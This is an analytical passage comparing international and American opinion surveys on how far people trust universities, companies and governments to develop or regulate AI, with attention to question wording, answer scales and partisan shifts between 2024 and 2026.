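Part of the strong link between trust and safeguards may come from the wording of the survey questions. The model's measure of trust includes whether people think AI systems are "safe and secure to use", and the safeguards items cover whether people think current rules are enough to make AI use safe. Someone who thinks AI is safe will tend to agree with both, so the two measures would rise and fall together even if laws had no effect on trust.

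The direction of influence is also unknown. Confidence in institutions could make people trust AI, but people who enjoy using AI might come to think well of the companies that make it and see little wrong with the current rules. A general tendency to trust, or a habit of giving positive answers, could also raise all the scores. Each person answered all the questions at one time, and a model of such data can fit equally well under several of these explanations. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes, although they call the four factors "drivers" of trust.

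The team measured both belief in safeguards and willingness to rely on AI in 2022 and 2024, so changes between the two surveys provide a rough check on the model. In South Korea, the average rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, but willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. In Japan, the safeguards rating rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.3. In Germany both ratings fell, which fits the model better. Different people answered each year, and other influences could have hidden an effect of safeguards. A much better test would be to tell a random half of respondents about a new AI law and then measure everyone's trust.

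## Whether other surveys find the same order

Other pollsters have rarely asked people to rate universities, hospitals, companies and governments on AI in the same poll. Most have asked about only one or two of them, with different wording and answer options, and most have surveyed only Americans. Their results are still useful for checking parts of the ranking, and polls from 2026 give some idea of how opinion has changed since the 2024 survey ended.

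### An American survey from 2018

The closest match is *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), which is older than all four KPMG surveys. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 through the polling company YouGov and asked how much confidence they had in various institutions "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", nearly the wording that Gillespie and colleagues later used. Respondents could choose a great deal of confidence, a fair amount, not too much, none or "I don't know", so there was no middle answer.

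Half of the Americans surveyed had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49 percent in the US military and 44 percent in technology companies. Universities and the armed forces also led technology companies in Australia two years later. The American margins are small, though. Each person rated five institutions drawn at random from a list of 15, so only about 670 people rated each one, and a gap between two institutions has to exceed 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The universities' lead over technology companies is just large enough, but chance could easily explain their lead over the military.

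Zhang and Dafoe also asked about managing the development and use of AI, and the order differed between the United States and Australia. In the United States, 41 percent had confidence in technology companies to manage AI and 26 percent in the federal government. In Australia in 2020, more people had high confidence in the federal government to regulate AI than in technology companies. The answer scales differ, so only the order within each country can be compared. American respondents may also have taken "manage" to mean running AI projects rather than writing laws, which would favour companies.

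Americans gave each big company lower ratings than "tech companies" in general. Facebook got the lowest ratings, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it to develop AI. The survey came two months after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak, but Facebook had already been rated poorly in a pilot the year before. Naming Meta and other firms could have lowered ratings in the 2024 survey too, if respondents saw the names.

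Zhang and Dafoe found no link between trust in particular types of institution and support for developing AI. This conflicts with the 2024 survey, in which people with more confidence in institutions were more likely to accept AI. Zhang and Dafoe hadn't planned their analysis in advance. It also used universities and non-profit organisations as the baseline for the other types, so it may have missed an effect of trust common to all institutions.

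### Governments as regulators of AI

The best outside check on the country results is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center in the United States. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much people trusted their own country, the United States, China and the European Union "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". In the median country, 55 percent had a lot of or some trust in their own country, and 32 percent had little or none.

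Eight of the 25 countries also stood out in the 2024 survey, India for high confidence in its government and the other seven for low confidence. The table gives Pew's results for all eight.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI (%) | Little or no trust (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 4 | 3 |
| Hungary | 56 | 33 | 10 |
| Spain | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| United States | 44 | 47 | 9 |
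| Japan | 41 | 39 | 21 |
| Italy | 37 | 48 | 15 |
| Argentina | 33 | 43 | 23 |
| Greece | 22 | 73 | 5 |

The two surveys mostly agree. India ranks first among Pew's 25 countries, and the five countries at the bottom of the table are among Pew's six least trusting (the sixth is Brazil). Spain and Hungary are the exceptions, since both are close to Pew's median. Pew asked about regulating AI rather than building it, and people in those two countries may expect the European Union to help enforce the rules.

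For nine of Pew's countries, the 2022 survey also gives an exact figure for confidence in government. Across the seven that are advanced economies, the two sets of results correlate at about 0.91. Adding Brazil and South Africa cuts the correlation to about 0.23. In Brazil, 70 percent had confidence in their government in 2022, but 36 percent trusted their country in 2025. In South Africa, the figures were 48 and 64 percent.

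Both countries had new governments by 2025, which could explain part of the change. The samples also differed. Pew interviewed people face to face in Brazil and South Africa, and about three in ten Brazilians and a third of South Africans had heard nothing about AI. Few such people would join an online panel. Online panel results therefore look more reliable for rich countries than for poorer ones, though this evidence comes from only two countries.

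Pew didn't survey China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so its results can't show whether people there were candid about their governments.

Poushter and colleagues also found that people with a favourable opinion of the United States, China or the European Union were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted their country to do so, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. These results, which come from different questions and better samples than Gillespie's, support her team's finding that answers about government and AI mostly reflect general trust in government.

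Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on AI, has a chapter on public opinion. The chapter is only partly independent evidence, because it draws on the 2024 Melbourne and KPMG survey as well as on Pew and the polling company Ipsos. According to the news site dev.ua, the report puts the share of Americans who trust their government to regulate AI responsibly at 31 percent, the lowest of the countries surveyed, compared with an average of 54 percent. In Pew's survey, the share was 44 percent in the United States and much lower in Greece, so the 31 percent must come from a different survey, probably the one by Ipsos.

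### Companies and their leaders

In recent American polls, most people distrust companies with AI. Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" In 2026, 27 percent answered "a lot" or "some" (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

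The people who run AI companies do no better. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 3 percent of Americans had a lot of trust in them, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had "not so much", and 45 percent had none. Warnings about rogue AI agents preceded the poll and may have lowered the ratings.

These results fit the low American ratings of big technology companies in 2024, but they don't settle whether companies rank above or below government. In Pew's poll of February 2026, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it. The government's rating is lower, but Pew asked about a different task for each.

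### How wording and answer scales change the result

The missing middle answer explains much of the gap between these figures and those of Gillespie and colleagues. In late 2022, 39 percent of Americans had low confidence in commercial organisations, so about 61 percent had at least moderate confidence. Yet when Gallup first asked in 2023, only 21 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* reports a 10-point rise to 31 percent, which implies the 21 percent figure for 2023.

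The answer scale could explain the whole gap only if about two-thirds of the 61 percent would have chosen "not much" or "not at all" on Gallup's scale. In advanced economies in 2024, 60 percent of respondents had at least moderate confidence in commercial organisations. This included 37 percent who chose the middle answer, or 62 percent of the group. If Americans answered similarly, nearly everyone who chose the middle answer would have had to choose "not much" or "not at all" on Gallup's scale. Some surely would, but probably not all, so differences in wording and sampling must matter too.

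Gallup asked about using AI "responsibly", while Gillespie and colleagues asked about using it "in the best interests of the public". A bank that uses AI to detect fraud without mishandling anyone's data is using it responsibly, but mainly in its own interest. Companies should therefore have scored higher on Gallup's question, but they scored lower. Gallup's word "businesses" may have reminded people of employers cutting jobs, whereas Gillespie and colleagues gave retailers and banks as examples of commercial organisations.

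Even small changes in wording can matter. In March 2025, 47 percent of Americans had little or no trust in "the United States" to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 62 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to do so in 2024, and 67 percent in 2026. People probably judge their country more kindly than its government, which is a more likely explanation than opinion improving by 15 points and then worsening by 20. Replacing "trust" with "confidence" could also have had an effect.

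The results differ again when a survey asks people to choose between institutions. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which Americans picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry led with 48 percent, followed by a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration with 33 percent. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted none of the bodies listed.

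In 2018 Americans had more confidence in technology companies than in the federal government to manage AI, but in Navigator's poll the proposed agency ranked above the companies. An agency that doesn't exist yet has no past failures, and people who distrust Congress or the president may imagine it as independent of both. The two results therefore don't show that Americans have come to prefer government to companies.

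### Changes in opinion since January 2025

Researchers can separate a change in opinion from a change in wording only by repeating the same question. Pew repeated two questions in the United States, and the answers changed little overall but a lot within the parties. The table gives the shares of people with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

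| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

Between the two polls, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Democrats lost confidence in the government and Republicans gained some, as usually happens with general trust in government when the presidency changes parties. The new administration's AI policies may have contributed as well, since people who disliked them had a separate reason to rate the government lower. Democrats and Republicans rated companies almost equally in 2024 but were 12 points apart in 2026, although the overall figure didn't change.

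The same reversal appears in answers about AI itself. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which summarizes online surveys from late 2024 and the summer of 2026, reports that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was almost unchanged at 46 percent. It fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. The fieldwork for the 2024 KPMG survey took place between the election and the inauguration, so its overall American figures may still be roughly right but be a poor guide to which Americans have confidence now.

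In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then fell to 27 percent in 2026. The latest fall was steepest among people aged 18 to 29, from 30 to 20 percent, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Younger people were more willing than older people to trust AI systems in the 2024 KPMG survey, but that greater trust may not extend to the companies behind the systems.

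Neither American party has gained much from the distrust. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Another 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job, and 31 percent of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI. These are judgments of politicians, and someone who distrusts politicians on AI could still trust the officials who run a hospital regulator or a tax office.

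There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Pew asked the question once, in a 25-country survey that ended only three months after the KPMG fieldwork, so the results can't show a trend. If opinion elsewhere also depends on who is in power, it could have shifted a good deal in any country whose government has changed since January 2025.

### Universities in surveys that no university runs

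Zhang and Dafoe worked at Oxford, so people answering their survey, like those answering Gillespie's, could have rated universities higher out of politeness to the researchers' university. Surveys by commercial pollsters are a better test because they don't give people this reason to favour universities.

Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) comes closest to repeating the ranking. The company surveyed 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026 about how much they trusted various institutions to use AI responsibly. Schools, universities and healthcare providers were near the top. More people distrusted than trusted large technology companies and AI companies, and the federal government came last. This is broadly the order that Gillespie and colleagues found in advanced economies, although Morning Consult used a different sample and its questionnaire did not carry a university's name.

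Navigator's result for independent experts supports the same conclusion, although the phrase "independent experts" is more flattering than the name of any real institution. Many people would picture academics, but others might think of campaigners or engineers who have left the industry. The finding that the public trusts universities highly is therefore fairly secure for the United States, but for other countries it still depends on the surveys by Gillespie's team.

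### Gaps in the outside evidence

Other surveys give much less support for healthcare institutions' place in the order than for universities'. Morning Consult's result covers one country on one day, and most other polls about AI and health measure views of the technology rather than trust in the institutions using it. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 Americans, 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). This is consistent with 72 percent of US workers trusting healthcare providers to develop and use AI in 2024. Patients may dislike being diagnosed by a computer precisely because they trust their doctor, and may expect the hospital to keep the doctor in charge.

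For defence forces, the only comparable outside figure is the 49 percent from 2018. It agrees with the high ratings in Gillespie's early surveys, but it is more than eight years old and covers only Americans.

No other survey has directly tested whether big technology companies rank second in emerging economies, because Pew's international question covered countries and the European Union but not companies. In Pew's survey, 79 percent of Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI and 79 percent trusted China, but only 46 percent trusted Nigeria. Since the United States and China have the largest technology companies, Nigerians might well rate the companies highly too. Indians were as confident as Nigerians in technology companies in 2024, but 89 percent of them trusted India to regulate AI, 64 percent trusted the United States and only 27 percent trusted China.
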